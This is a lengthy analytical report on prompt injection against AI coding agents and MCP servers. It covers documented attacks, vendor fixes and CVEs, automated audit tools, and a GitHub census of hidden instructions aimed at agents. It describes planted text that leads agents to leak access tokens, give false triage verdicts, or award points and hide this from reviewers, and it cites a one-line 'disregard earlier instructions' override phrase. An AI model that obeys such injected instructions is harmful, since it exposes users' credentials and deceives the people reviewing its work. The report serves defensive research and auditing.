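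Case reports are even weaker evidence of how common a flaw is. Tenet found 2,388 organizations where an attacker could plant text because their Sentry keys would accept an invented error. The attack also needs a developer at the organization to connect an agent to Sentry and ask it about errors, and the count doesn't show how many do. The claim that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable to the later attack has a similar problem. Infosecurity Magazine reports alongside it that 42 percent of those companies use Cloudflare and 48 percent use the monitoring service Datadog, but these figures don't show how many let an agent read the product's logs and change the company's settings.

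Such numbers also become less precise as other writers repeat them. Tenet wrote that more than 100 agents acted on its planted errors in "controlled testing", and Muncaster describes more than 100 "real-world targets". CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* says the attack has compromised several Fortune 500 companies. Readers could take the headline to mean a hundred different products, but the reports name only three. The article also says it is unclear whether anyone has used the technique outside the tests.

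Fendley and colleagues come closer to measuring how common the problem is. They collected 112,568 workflows from active GitHub repositories, and their software found 4,174 that an outsider could hijack, or 3.7 percent. They ran workflows in private copies with fake secrets, and counted a new vulnerability only when the software had produced an attack that worked from beginning to end. They collected from any active repository that had workflows, so the percentage among workflows that run an agent is presumably higher. The 4,174 findings are also not independent, because they involve 15 widely used components. A flaw in one component can make hundreds of workflows vulnerable, and one repair can fix them.

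The paper's list of selected examples also shows that a warning in the prompt can fail to stop an attack. The attack succeeded on all nine GitHub workflows listed, of which six had some protection in the prompt and three had restrictions in the code. One of the nine belonged to the Model Context Protocol project. But the list includes only successful attacks, so it is not evidence of how many attacks the same protections stopped.

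That bias affects case reports in general. Security firms have much more reason to publish an attack that works than a week of failure, so readers see the successes without the failed attempts. Invariant recommends its own Guardrails and MCP-scan products as remedies, and Tenet concludes that the only place left to catch the attack is "at the agent's runtime", which is the kind of protection it sells. Vendors have confirmed several of the demonstrations, and the firms' interest in publishing them doesn't make them false. In a rare report of a failure, Microsoft says its team first set a leading AI model to search for flaws automatically, and the model found nothing in an hour. The team mentions this in its account of how it later succeeded, with the source code and people directing the search.

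The number of reports also depends on how many people are looking. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists many attacks that one researcher, Johann Rehberger, published in August 2025 on products including Cursor, Amp and Devin. The Kiro attack was the 26th in that series. A product with many published flaws may simply have attracted more attention than one with none.

Published reports also understate the problem, because criminals don't write up their successes. Microsoft began its research after seeing some real attempts in public repositories. In one, someone had copied a large open-source project's documentation and set up an agent to answer every new issue. An issue disguised as a feature request led the agent to add malicious code to a page and propose the change in a pull request. If someone had merged it, the page would have sent visitors' login tokens to the attacker. Microsoft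 believes the person was using the copy to test which instructions work before trying them on a real target.

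## How vendors responded and what they changed

A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it to the vendor privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. The vendor may pay a reward, called a bug bounty. It may also rate the flaw's severity and publish a CVE, a public identifier for a recognised software vulnerability. Security scanners check a company's installed software against lists of CVEs, so a flaw that isn't listed normally raises no alert. Of the six cases described so far, published accounts mention a CVE only for Kiro.

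### Microsoft's reply on Azure DevOps

Microsoft acknowledged and triaged Manifold's report, according to Underhill. A spokesperson thanked Manifold and called the behavior "a known class of AI risk" that informs the company's work on its safeguards. The Hacker News notes that Microsoft did not say whether it would change the code or assign a CVE. As of July 21, 2026, the newest release, version 2.8.0 from June 24, did not fix the flaw, and The Hacker News found no CVE in public databases. The published accounts give no severity rating or bounty. They also omit the date of Manifold's report, so outsiders can't tell how long Microsoft had known.

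Two weeks later Microsoft had finished consolidating the local server's tools to match the hosted version. It could easily have added the missing wrapper then, but its August 5 announcement mentions neither the flaw nor a fix. The posts on Microsoft's Azure DevOps blog from October 26 to November 30 don't mention them either, although they include guidance on new vulnerabilities in Node.js and in PHP, a language that Azure DevOps doesn't use to handle customers' requests.

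Microsoft could have fixed the flaw in an ordinary release without announcing it, as other vendors did with similar flaws, so its silence doesn't prove that the flaw is still there.

Microsoft does issue CVEs for MCP servers when the flaw is of a familiar kind. In April 2026 it published CVE-2026-32211 for an Azure MCP server that did not check who was connecting, even though its own record classifies the flaw as one in a hosted service that customers did not have to update. *Azure MCP Server Missing Authentication*, a page by the security vendor PolicyLayer, identifies the product as the Azure DevOps package that developers install themselves, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's record.

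### The record in the other cases

The dates for Comment and Control in this table come from BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*, which summarises Guan's timeline.

| Case | Reported | First known change | Published | Rating and bounty | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server | Not stated | Not stated | May 2025 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Code Security Review | October 17, 2025 | November 25, 2025 | April 15, 2026 | 9.4; $100 | None at publication |
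| Gemini CLI Action | October 29, 2025 | Date not stated | April 15, 2026 | No rating given; $1,337 | None at publication |
| GitHub Copilot's coding agent | February 8, 2026 | March 4, 2026 | April 15, 2026 | No rating given; $500 | None at publication |
| Claude Code GitHub Action | April 29, 2026 | May 5, 2026, in version 2.1.128 | June 5, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Agentjacking (Sentry) | June 3, 2026 | June 2026 | June 9, 2026 | Not stated | None by mid-June |
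| Kiro | February 2026 | Version 0.11 | July 2026 | Not stated | CVE-2026-10591, for a related weakness |
| Azure DevOps | Not stated | None by July 21, 2026 | July 21, 2026 | Not stated | None by July 21, 2026 |

Anthropic took Guan's report on Claude Code Security Review seriously but fixed very little. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, reports that the company first asked whether the attack could also steal access tokens or API keys, and Guan showed that it could. Anthropic then raised its rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale, where 9.0 and above is critical. The fix blocked the agent from running one command, which lists the programs on a machine and can reveal the credentials they hold. In the post that ThreatCluster copied, Guan objected that the agent could get the same data another way.

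The $100 bounty seems low for a flaw rated 9.4. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* offers a partial explanation, reporting that Anthropic's bounty programme treats flaws in agent tooling separately from model safety failures.

GitHub first closed the report on Copilot as "informative", a label for findings that need no action, and told Guan that the issue was known and that staff couldn't reproduce it. Guan went back to Copilot's published code and found the filter meant to keep credentials away from the agent's commands, which showed that GitHub had tried to prevent such a leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500. According to BestHub's timeline, GitHub deployed a fix the same day. But in its closing message, which Guan quotes, GitHub described a "previously identified architectural limitation" that it was still looking for ways to restrict, so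 any fix was probably partial.

Sentry acknowledged Tenet Security's report on the day it arrived but declined to fix the cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It did add a filter that blocks one string from Tenet's research, but Falcon Internet, a hosting company, points out that an attacker who reads the research can change the wording. Sentry's argument holds for its error collection, because a service that takes reports from the browsers of unknown visitors can't tell a real crash from an invented one. But Tenet also blamed Sentry's MCP server for giving agents the text of these reports as though it were trustworthy. Sentry could mark the text as untrusted there and still accept every error report.

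The GitHub MCP server attack of May 2025 led to no comparable exchange, since Invariant itself said the server's code was not at fault. Kiro's disclosure was more conventional. AWS published its CVE in June 2026 and fixed the editor in version 0.11, and the researchers published their findings in July.

Only three rows of the table have exact dates for both the report and the vendor's first change. The changes came 6, 24 and 39 days after the reports, but three cases are too few to show how long such repairs usually take. The first change also may not have stopped the attack. Anthropic released its fix after 39 days, and Guan considered it easy to bypass.

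### Does it count as a vulnerability?

Microsoft's reply to The Hacker News emphasised that the attacker must already have write access to a project and that a second person must ask an AI tool to process the text. A reasonable defence of the company is that the software worked as its developers intended, because the server fetched a description that the reviewer was entitled to read and every later call was within the reviewer's rights. In 2025, DevClass described the attack on GitHub's MCP server in the same way. The researchers partly agree. Guan writes that the injection "is not a bug", because an agent has to read such text to do its job, and Tenet attributes the problem to a limitation of the models that nobody can patch.

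If that is right, a CVE could mislead people. A CVE lists the affected versions and usually a safe one, but no version of the Azure DevOps server can make it safe to give a model text written by a stranger.

The two preconditions are a weak reason not to count Manifold's flaw as a vulnerability, though. Many recognised vulnerabilities need a low-level account and an unsuspecting user. CVSS has one entry for the privileges an attacker needs and another for whether a user has to do something, so both conditions normally affect the severity rating. The missing authentication check needed neither privileges nor a user's help, and its published entries work out to a score of 9.1. Changing only those two entries, to low privileges and a required user action, lowers the score to 7.3, which CVSS still labels high. That isn't a rating of Manifold's flaw, whose other entries could differ. For example,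 an assessor might treat the need for auto-approve as making the attack harder.

The argument against Microsoft is that it had already acknowledged the risk. Microsoft (2025) published advice on mitigating indirect prompt injection through MCP in April 2025, two months before the first preview of the Azure DevOps server. It later wrapped wiki pages and build logs because other people write them, which is also true of pull request descriptions. By this argument, the omission is an ordinary programming mistake in which one function lacks a safeguard that its developers had put in similar functions.

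GitHub had already yielded to this kind of argument when Guan used Copilot's own filter to get the report reopened. Microsoft's security researchers had also made the argument. In June 2026, Microsoft said Anthropic's sandbox had a vulnerability because it didn't cover the file-reading tool. Six weeks later, when Manifold published the same kind of gap in a Microsoft product, Microsoft described it as a class of risk.

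The two gaps differ, and that difference is Microsoft's best argument. A sandbox keeps the key out of the agent's reach, so the key stays safe whatever the model does, and a developer can check that the sandbox contains no key. Spotlighting only makes the model less likely to follow injected instructions, so adding the wrapper to pull requests might not stop Manifold's attack. Kiro's flaw is closer to the sandbox case. The editor loaded a changed list of servers even after the developer had refused, which is wrong however the model behaves, and a developer can verify the repair.

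This difference justifies careful wording in an advisory, but not the lack of one. Microsoft could have told customers that pull request descriptions reach the agent unmarked and that wrapping them will reduce the risk without removing it. Customers would then have known to switch off auto-approve for reviews or restrict the agent's token.

Judging flaws only by the vendor's earlier safeguards would also favor vendors that had built none. A vendor that built a guardrail would be responsible for every flaw in it, while one without a guardrail could say that its product was working as designed. Anthropic came close to saying this when it told Guan that its review tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", but it still rated the flaw as critical and paid for the report. That rating reflects what an attacker could gain, which seems the better test.

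### Where the repairs act

Some vendors changed the text that a server returns. Sentry's filter is the narrowest change, since it blocks one string and lets any other through. Microsoft's helper covers a whole path, but only where a developer has called it. Two other MCP servers apply a safeguard to every response. Buildkite, which sells build automation, passes all of its MCP server's responses through filters that remove invisible characters and control sequences, clean up HTML and neutralise strings that imitate the markers between roles in a model's context. The filters cover commit messages and pipeline names as well as build logs, so Buildkite's developers don't have to decide which fields an outsider might have written. *MCP for Azure DevOps Boards v0.7.0*, a release from a small independent project that built a server for Microsoft's service, adds a warning about untrusted content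 to every tool response. Either design prevents a developer from leaving one tool unprotected by mistake, as happened at Microsoft, but the model may still follow instructions in the text it receives.

Anthropic made both fixes on the client, in the program that runs the model's tool calls. In Claude Code Security Review, it blocked a command. In the Claude Code GitHub Action, it stopped the file-reading tool from opening a number of system files where running programs' credentials can be found. Each change blocks a known path to the secrets but leaves them in place. Microsoft's researchers observed that the key would not have been there to read if the file-reading tool had run in the same sandbox as the shell. That would have closed every such path through this tool, including ones nobody had found yet. For commands, Guan similarly recommends allowing only the few the agent needs, instead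 of banning dangerous ones as researchers report them.

Other measures concern permissions. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that it was adding labels to the hosted server's tools to show which only read data, which can destroy data and which interact with the outside world. A host could use the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. They would have been of limited use against Manifold's attack, because it obtained the secret by reading a wiki page, a step correctly labelled "read-only". Limiting the agent's access is more effective. The Hacker News recommends giving the agent a token for only the project under review and loading only the groups of tools it needs, which the local server already allowed. The agent then can't leak another project's wiki, whatever instructions a pull request contains. However, the user has to set this up, and a developer who reviews code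 in ten projects may prefer one broad token to a separate one for each project.

Permission rules can also restrict whose text an agent reads. After the attack on GitHub's MCP server, someone proposed an optional filter that would give the agent issues and comments only from people who can push code to the repository. DevClass called the idea interesting but crude, because it would hide many useful contributions. The filter would block all such attacks by strangers on public repositories, but not the Azure DevOps attack, where the attacker had write access.

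Platform changes can protect many vendors' agents at once. GitHub's March 2026 security roadmap for Actions includes two planned measures mentioned in Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. Scoped secrets would let maintainers limit which parts of a workflow receive a credential, and an egress firewall would restrict which outside addresses a runner can contact. The firewall would not have stopped Comment and Control, where the stolen keys left through GitHub itself. Scoped secrets could have helped, because an agent can't publish a credential its job never received.

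A fix is less likely to come from the protocol itself. Kale (2026), who builds agent systems for businesses, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July 28, 2026 revision shifts enforcement from the protocol to the companies and developers who use it. Kale adds that a new 12-month deprecation policy keeps these changes in place until at least mid-2027. If so, every server and host will still need its own guardrails, and each can have its own gaps.

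The remaining changes are to documentation and leave the code as vulnerable as before. Anthropic now warns users that Claude Code Security Review isn't hardened against prompt injection and tells them to run it only on trusted pull requests. It also recommends a GitHub setting that makes a maintainer approve each run for an outside contributor. That can work against an instruction in a pull request's title, which the maintainer can see. But a project probably wants a security review most when it doesn't know the contributor, so running the tool only on trusted pull requests gives up much of its value. Microsoft's advice to look over a change before giving it to an agent doesn't help against hidden instructions like Manifold's.

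### What the public record leaves out

According to *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, Anthropic, Google and GitHub all patched without issuing a CVE or publishing an advisory. Anthropic's users didn't learn why they should update until Guan's post, 141 days after the fix. Many projects pin the actions in their workflows to a fixed version to keep out malicious updates, so they keep the flaw until somebody changes the version by hand. Guan told Lyons that some users were certainly still on a vulnerable version and might never find out.

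Those users can't easily check whether someone has stolen their credentials. Lyons notes that, after the theft, an attacker can change the pull request's title back to something ordinary, close the request and delete the agent's comment. An advisory would at least have given maintainers a reason to replace their keys.

Rejected reports are also missing from the public record. GitHub first called the Copilot flaw a known issue, and it would have stayed that way if Guan had accepted the answer. There is no public count of researchers who did accept such an answer. Outsiders also can't see a repair to a hosted service unless the company announces it. Customers can learn whether the hosted Azure DevOps server has the wrapper only if Microsoft tells them or a researcher repeats the attack.

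The number of CVEs is a poor guide to which product is safer. Kiro has a public CVE entry because AWS published one, while Claude Code Security Review had none when Guan's post appeared, even though Anthropic had rated a flaw in it 9.4.

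## Audits of MCP servers

Manifold found the gap in Microsoft's server by reading the source code, which works well for one server. But *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counted 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry, too many to review by hand, so researchers have automated the search. Some methods need the source code, some need a running server, and some need only the list of tools. They also count different things as flaws, so their totals can't be compared directly.

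### Tracing data through code

The usual automated technique is taint analysis. An analyst specifies which values an attacker can control (sources), which operations are dangerous (sinks) and which functions make a value safe (sanitisers). A program then searches the code for any path from a source to a sink that doesn't pass through a sanitiser.

*VIPER-MCP* (2026) searches MCP servers for paths from the arguments of a tool call (the sources) to operations such as running a shell command or opening a file (the sinks), then tries to build a working attack for each path it finds. In an attack through a tool's output, the data moves the other way, from the tool into the model's context. An analyser that doesn't treat the context as a sink won't flag a function that only returns a pull request.

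Other surveys of MCP flaws also overlook text returned to the model. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) sorts 53 known vulnerabilities into seven categories, none of which covers such text. Command injection accounts for 27 of the vulnerabilities. An earlier audit, summarised in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), ran a general-purpose analyser on 583 servers and found vulnerabilities in 7.2 percent. A separate scan found poisoned tool descriptions in 5.5 percent of 83 servers. A server could pass both checks and still return unmarked third-party text to an agent.

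Mainstream code scanners have started to cover prompts. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) announced a check for JavaScript and TypeScript in July. According to GitHub's *System prompt injection*, the check reports code that puts user-controlled data into a system prompt or a tool description, and gives the flaw a severity of 7.8. Developers can fix this flaw by moving the data elsewhere, but that fix isn't available for tool output, which is one of the places where outside data normally belongs.

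### Auditing workflow files

CI agents are easier to audit in one respect, because a public repository's workflow file shows who can start the agent, what text goes into its prompt and which secrets it receives. In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman writes that the security company Aikido searched for workflows that put untrusted text, such as an issue's title, into an agent's prompt and give the agent privileged credentials and tools that can run commands or edit the repository. Aikido published rules for finding these workflows with Opengrep, a program that matches patterns in code. A match does not prove that a workflow can be exploited, and Daelman writes that Aikido had confirmed a way to exploit only some of the workflows.

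Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, tested Aikido's rules on 13,392 workflows that use AI components. The rules raised 1,658 alerts. Their own taint analyser, TaintAWI, raised 519, and after checking each by hand they judged 496 exploitable. Aikido's rules caught only 73 of those 496. The comparison favors TaintAWI because all 496 came from its own alerts, but Aikido's rules do have a gap. A rule that examines only the prompt can't detect when a workflow passes the agent's answer to a later script, such as one that labels issues, and this happened in 419 of the 496 cases.

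TaintAWI first found suspicious paths in 881 workflows, then dropped 362 because an access check stopped outsiders from starting the agent. It did not count sentences in the prompt telling the agent to ignore injected instructions as a defense, since the agent reads those sentences in the same context as the attack.

Auditing workflow files isn't enough, because outside text can reach the model without appearing in the workflow's prompt. Wang and colleagues advise maintainers to put only an issue's number in the prompt and let the agent fetch the text with a restricted command, but the text still reaches the model as tool output. Daelman reports that when a workflow let any user start Claude Code, Aikido could almost always make Claude leak a privileged token, even if Claude had fetched the text itself.

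### Combinations of tools

An attack often needs several tools, each harmless alone. Invariant Labs (2025) calls a dangerous sequence of tool calls a "toxic flow" and tries to find such sequences before attackers use them. Its analyser builds a graph of the orders in which an agent could call its tools. It labels each tool by how trustworthy and sensitive its data is and whether the tool could send data out, then scores the sequences that could lead to a leak. According to Milanta and Beurer-Kellner, the attack on GitHub's MCP server was among the first that this approach found.

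The analyser covers the agent's whole setup, including servers from different vendors, but a warning means only that a bad sequence is possible. Such a sequence is always possible for an agent with all three elements of the lethal trifecta, and many developers need all three. Invariant's announcement gives no error rates.

Running the tools provides firmer evidence. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) had a language model read the descriptions of 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers, and people checked its answers. This identified 5,666 tools that might bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. The researchers then had an agent call tools from this group, using marked inputs and fake secrets where they could, and examined the logs. The tests confirmed that 1,062 tools could do at least one of these things, including 487 that bring in outside text. Only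 two servers had confirmed tools of all three kinds, which supports Invariant's focus on combinations.

The other 4,604 tools may not be safe. About 30 percent of the servers required accounts that were hard to get, and others needed a complicated setup or didn't run reliably.

### Judging a tool by its description

Zhang and colleagues, at Arizona State University, tested how much an auditor can learn without source code or a running server. They found that 3,007 servers in the registry, or 16 percent, gave a remote address but no package or link to source code. Testing a live service is also risky, because other people's agents might read the planted text. Their program, MCPSEC, uses only the names, descriptions and input formats that a server publishes for its tools. (Zhao and colleagues' program has nearly the same name, MCP-SEC, but is unrelated.)

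The researchers drew 20 servers at random from 86 popular ones and sampled up to ten tools from each, 177 in all. The servers cover web search, browser control, collaboration services and cloud platforms. The sample includes the GitHub and Sentry servers but not the Azure DevOps server. All 20 are open source, so the researchers could check MCPSEC's answers against code it had not received.

MCPSEC uses the language model GPT-5.4 in two stages. In the first, the model guesses which outside services each tool probably contacts, where it might store data and what it returns. Ordinary code assembles these guesses into data paths and checks that each path connects a source an attacker could influence to the tool's output. The researchers prompted the model to include uncertain guesses because they preferred false alarms to missed paths. In the second stage, the model rates each path on four conditions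 and writes a short attack scenario for any path it rates as vulnerable. MCPSEC flags every tool with at least one such path.

The table applies the four conditions to two imaginary tools for a public GitHub repository. The first returns a pull request's title unchanged, and the second returns only the number of open pull requests.

| Condition | Pull request title | Number of open pull requests |
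|---|---|---|
| Payload fidelity: does the attacker's text arrive intact? | High; the tool copies the title | Low; the tool returns only a total |
| Attacker control: who can write the source? | Medium; the attacker needs an account | Medium; an attacker can open more pull requests |
| Expressiveness: can the output contain an instruction? | High; a title is free text | Low; a number can't give an order |
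| Sanitisation: does the server filter the text? | None | None |

The title meets all four conditions for an attack. It is short, but Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review needed only a title. The second tool also has no filter, but it is safe because it returns a number, which cannot contain an instruction.

The ratings are coarse. "Medium" control covers any attacker who needs an account or a role on the platform, so a stranger with a free GitHub account gets the same rating as Manifold's attacker, who already had write access to a project at the victim's company.

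MCPSEC's main advantage over the baseline was that it examined individual fields. The baseline agent used the same language model and four conditions and could revise its answer, but it lacked the step that reconstructs data paths. It tended to assess an operation as a whole and ruled out merging a pull request, for example, as a trusted action on the platform. MCPSEC checked what the merge tool might return, which can include a title that someone else wrote.

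### What the checks found

MCPSEC flagged 143 of the 177 tools. The evaluators checked its work in four steps, with more evidence at each.

| Evidence | Tools checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 143 flagged | Attack scenario plausible for 85.3% |
| Source code | 143 flagged | Plausible for 73.4%, partly plausible for 2.1% |
| Running the tool with ordinary data | 143 flagged | Outside text could reach the output of 72.7% |
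| Planted test text | 177, where a test was safe and possible | 95 confirmed vulnerable |

For the third step, the evaluators logged data as it arrived from the outside service and again as the tool returned it. Sixteen tools returned the text word for word. Another 88 reformatted it or selected certain fields but left enough for an instruction to survive. These 104 tools make up the 72.7 percent.

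In the final step, the evaluators put a harmless marker in a source they controlled, such as the body of an issue, and checked whether it appeared in the tool's output. They then replaced the marker with an injected instruction inside their own copy of the server, which kept the instruction off public services, and checked whether the server removed it. Because these tests didn't measure whether a model would obey the instruction, "confirmed vulnerable" describes only what reaches the model.

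One attack was carried out in full, using Chrome's developer-tools server and an agent with a locally run model. The agent was supposed to summarise a web page, but it followed an instruction on the page and sent another server fake login data stored in the browser.

The evaluators were some of the paper's authors, which is a weakness. At least two of them judged each tool, and they agreed on 83.3 percent of the individual judgments before discussing their differences. They rated the four conditions without seeing MCPSEC's ratings.

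### Why the study reports recall without precision

MCPSEC flagged 94 of the 95 tools confirmed as vulnerable, a recall of 98.9 percent, while the baseline flagged 81, or 85.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues could not calculate precision, the share of flagged tools that are vulnerable, because they didn't know which of the 82 unconfirmed tools were safe. Some of those tools return no outside text. Others needed a paid subscription or would have deleted or published something during a test, and for some the evaluators couldn't determine whether the tool was vulnerable.

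The published counts still give a lower limit on precision. If every unconfirmed tool were safe, precision would be 66 percent for MCPSEC (94 of 143) and 83 percent for the baseline (81 of 98). MCPSEC found 13 more confirmed tools than the baseline but raised 45 more alarms. That may be acceptable for a first check, but an auditor has to investigate each alarm.

A scanner can also get high recall by flagging nearly everything. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash instead of GPT-5.4, MCPSEC flagged 164 of the 177 tools and missed none of the confirmed ones. The GPT-5.4 version still did much better than chance, since flagging 143 tools at random would catch about 77 of the 95 confirmed ones.

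The most useful result may be that only one of the 34 tools MCPSEC didn't flag turned out to be vulnerable. An auditor could reasonably leave such tools until last. However, the final tests reused settings from the runtime checks, which had covered only flagged tools, so the evaluators may have been better prepared to find flaws in flagged tools than in unflagged ones.

### Protection by accident

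Of the 143 flagged tools, 132 did not sanitise outside text, five filtered it partly, and six filtered it effectively. Yet after reading the source code, the evaluators rejected or partly rejected the attack scenarios for 38 tools, far more than deliberate filtering could explain.

Most of these tools were protected by their ordinary design. Of the 38, 24 reduced outside content to something like an identifier, a count or a status code, and 22 summarised or reformatted it in a way that broke up the attacker's text. Effective filtering was a factor in only six. For nine, MCPSEC had identified the wrong source. Some tools fall into more than one group.

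Few developers write filters against injected instructions, but many write tools that return short answers. A tool for closing an issue, for example, may return only "closed" because the agent needs nothing else. A short answer can also protect better than a filter, which has to recognise an instruction however the attacker words it. A status code is too short to contain an instruction.

Unplanned protection can also disappear without anyone noticing. If a later version returns the whole issue to save the agent a second call, it will include the attacker's text, and no security test would catch the change. Zhang and colleagues recommend deliberately returning only an identifier, count or status when the task needs no more. This would reduce the number of tools that need other protection, but it can't help an agent that has to read a pull request's description to review it.

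### Is a data path a vulnerability?

Zhang and colleagues count a tool as vulnerable if text that an attacker controls can reach the model's context in a form that still works as an instruction, whether or not any model would follow it. They argue that the success of an actual attack depends too much on its wording and on the model to be the criterion. Zhao and colleagues saw the same chain of tools leak data with some models and not with others. The developer of an MCP server usually doesn't choose the model. A rating based on today's models could also be wrong after the next release, while the attacker's path to the context stays the same until someone changes the server.

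Security engineers fix SQL injection vulnerabilities without waiting for somebody to exploit them, and GitHub's check for system prompts follows the same principle. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* likewise advises assuming that an injection will succeed wherever an attacker controls the input.

The definition is so broad that it covers nearly every tool that reads what other people write. A parameterised query removes an SQL injection flaw and the website keeps working, but a tool for reading issues has to return their text, so it can avoid being classed as vulnerable only by filtering or withholding that text. Microsoft's wrapper probably wouldn't change the classification, because delimiters leave the instruction intact, and the study's examples of effective sanitisation are escaping, filtering and redaction. The wiki path that Microsoft had covered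 and the pull request path it had missed would then both count as vulnerable. That is defensible, but it doesn't help a developer with dozens of flagged tools decide where to start.

The definition also leaves out what an attacker could gain, which depends on the agent's other tools. MCPSEC assesses each tool separately, so it gives a web search tool the same rating whether or not the agent can also open private repositories. Invariant Labs includes the other tools in its analysis, and Wang and colleagues include the checks on who can start the agent. Those additions bring the result closer to what people usually mean by a vulnerability. MCPSEC's results are better described as exposure, meaning a list of the places where outside text can enter.

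Microsoft's developers could still have used such a list to find and investigate every tool that MCPSEC flagged but that did not call their wrapper function. At the study's average cost of $1.65 per server, a developer could repeat this check for every release.

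## Hidden instructions found on GitHub

An audit can show that a tool would pass a stranger's instructions to an agent, but not whether strangers write such instructions. Case reports can't settle this either, because the researchers usually plant the instructions themselves. In a census from November 2026, Nakibly and Babo, of the security company Radware, searched GitHub for instructions that other people had planted in text that GitHub doesn't display but an agent receives. They searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, and the READMEs of the two million repositories with the most stars. Among the issues, pull requests and comments, 2,281 items had hidden text addressed to AI. Only 43 of these were attacks, and two thirds were notes that projects had written for their own agents.

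### From 142.7 million items to 2,281

Two thirds of the items come from a crawl of every public issue and pull request created on GitHub between June 1 and September 30, 2026. Nakibly and Babo used GH Archive, a public record of GitHub events, for earlier months and for all comments. The archive has become very incomplete, and in August 2026 it held about 2 percent as many issues as the crawl.

Nakibly and Babo searched one month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. After they excluded the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, and 116 of those were false. Of the false matches, 53 were ordinary English, such as "return exactly". Another 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests for software that detects or removes injections. People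 who build defences work on GitHub and store their examples there, so a keyword search finds those examples too. It also misses any attack in unexpected wording or another language.

The census therefore searched for hidden text rather than specific wording. A program extracted the HTML comments from each item and discarded markers that well-known bots leave. Most of the remaining comments were harmless, so two language models sorted them, another program compared them with projects' templates, and people reviewed the rest.

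| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Nakibly and Babo searched all issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| The program found hidden text | 4,902,477 |
| A fast model, GPT-5.6 Luna, flagged possible injections | 34,448 |
| A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, kept the likely ones | 13,141 |
| The template check removed text that projects had supplied | 5,251 |
| Reviewers confirmed hidden text addressed to AI | 2,281 |

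GitHub copies a project's template, including any hidden comments, into every new issue or pull request. If a template tells agents to identify themselves, a classifier finds that instruction in each pull request and attributes it to the contributor. To account for this, Nakibly and Babo compared the hidden text with every version of the projects' templates since August 2025. In 7,890 of the 13,141 items (60 percent), all the hidden text came from a template.

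The reviewers then rejected more than half of what was left. The classifier was least reliable on attacks. It had labelled 1,019 of the remaining 5,251 items as attacks, but the reviewers agreed on only 32. They found another 11 attacks among items the classifier had labelled as attempts to influence an agent's writing. Without review, the classifier's labels would have overstated the number of attacks by a factor of more than 20 and missed a quarter of the real ones.

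### Four uses of hidden text

Nakibly and Babo sorted the findings by whose agent the text addresses and whom it would harm.

| Use | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party orchestration: a project coordinates its own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims an issue so that others leave it alone |
| Content override: the author steers what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A note asks Copilot to write its review in Japanese |
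| Defensive text: a project restricts or exposes agents | 345 | 15% | A template tells agents not to fill in the section for humans |
| Attack: the author turns someone else's agent against them | 43 | 2% | An issue tells an agent to send away its access token |

Wording alone can't separate these groups. An instruction to skip a check is configuration if maintainers write it for their own triage agent, but an attack if it comes from an outsider.

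About 40 percent of the content overrides set the language, tone or format of a team's own AI reviewer. Another 11 percent contain plans written for an agent and hidden from the pull request's human reviewers. Some overrides are close to attacks. The screenpipe project, for example, asks every agent to add its promotional header to new files, even in other people's projects. Defensive text mostly manages agents that work openly on a project. Only 4 percent of the defensive text in the crawl consisted of traps, such as a request that automated agents add emojis to a pull request's title.

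The rate of hidden text addressed to AI more than doubled during the crawl, from 7.0 items per million in June to 15.4 in September. Nearly all of the increase came from projects coordinating their own agents, and the five largest of these projects account for 56 percent of that category. Attacks did not increase. There were 15 in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September, and one account posted 11 of the June attacks.

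Only 107 of the two million repositories had hidden text for AI in their README. Four of these contained attacks, but two were renamed copies of the others, so there were only two different attack texts. One was an instruction for language models to buy a cryptocurrency token, which the project's own lead developer had added. The other was an instruction for coding agents to download and run a complete training procedure without asking the user to confirm. Nakibly and Babo also checked 250,000 repositories that were only days old, in case attackers preferred throwaway projects, and found no attacks in their READMEs.

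### The 43 attacks

Nineteen of the attacks tried to steal secrets from an agent. One appeared in July 2026 in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. A maintainer would have seen an ordinary bug report, but it contained a hidden comment addressed to the project's agent for finding duplicate issues. The comment named the shell tool that agent uses and told the agent to copy the workflow's access token to a place where a later step might publish it.

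Sixteen attacks tried to get an agent to do an extra task. Eleven were copies of one issue that a single account had filed in its own repositories, instructing any agent that took up the work to first star all the account's repositories and follow the account. Another targeted a small game bot on the chat service Discord. The bot's owner has a coding agent build features that users request, and one user's request for a new command included a hidden instruction to award that user a million points and keep this secret during review.

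The other eight tried to make an agent give a false verdict. In a Microsoft repository, a hidden note to the triage agent claimed that the issue had already passed review and told the agent to output the values that would let the issue through. This kind of attack can work without a shell or a secret, as long as the workflow relies on the agent's answer.

The attackers chose their targets. Twenty-four attacks addressed a particular agent run by the project, most often a triage agent. Nine attacks named tools or output fields that appear only in the project's workflow files, so the attackers must have read those files first. Nineteen attacks, or 44 percent of the total, were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the search company Elastic. Without the eleven copies, the share is 59 percent.

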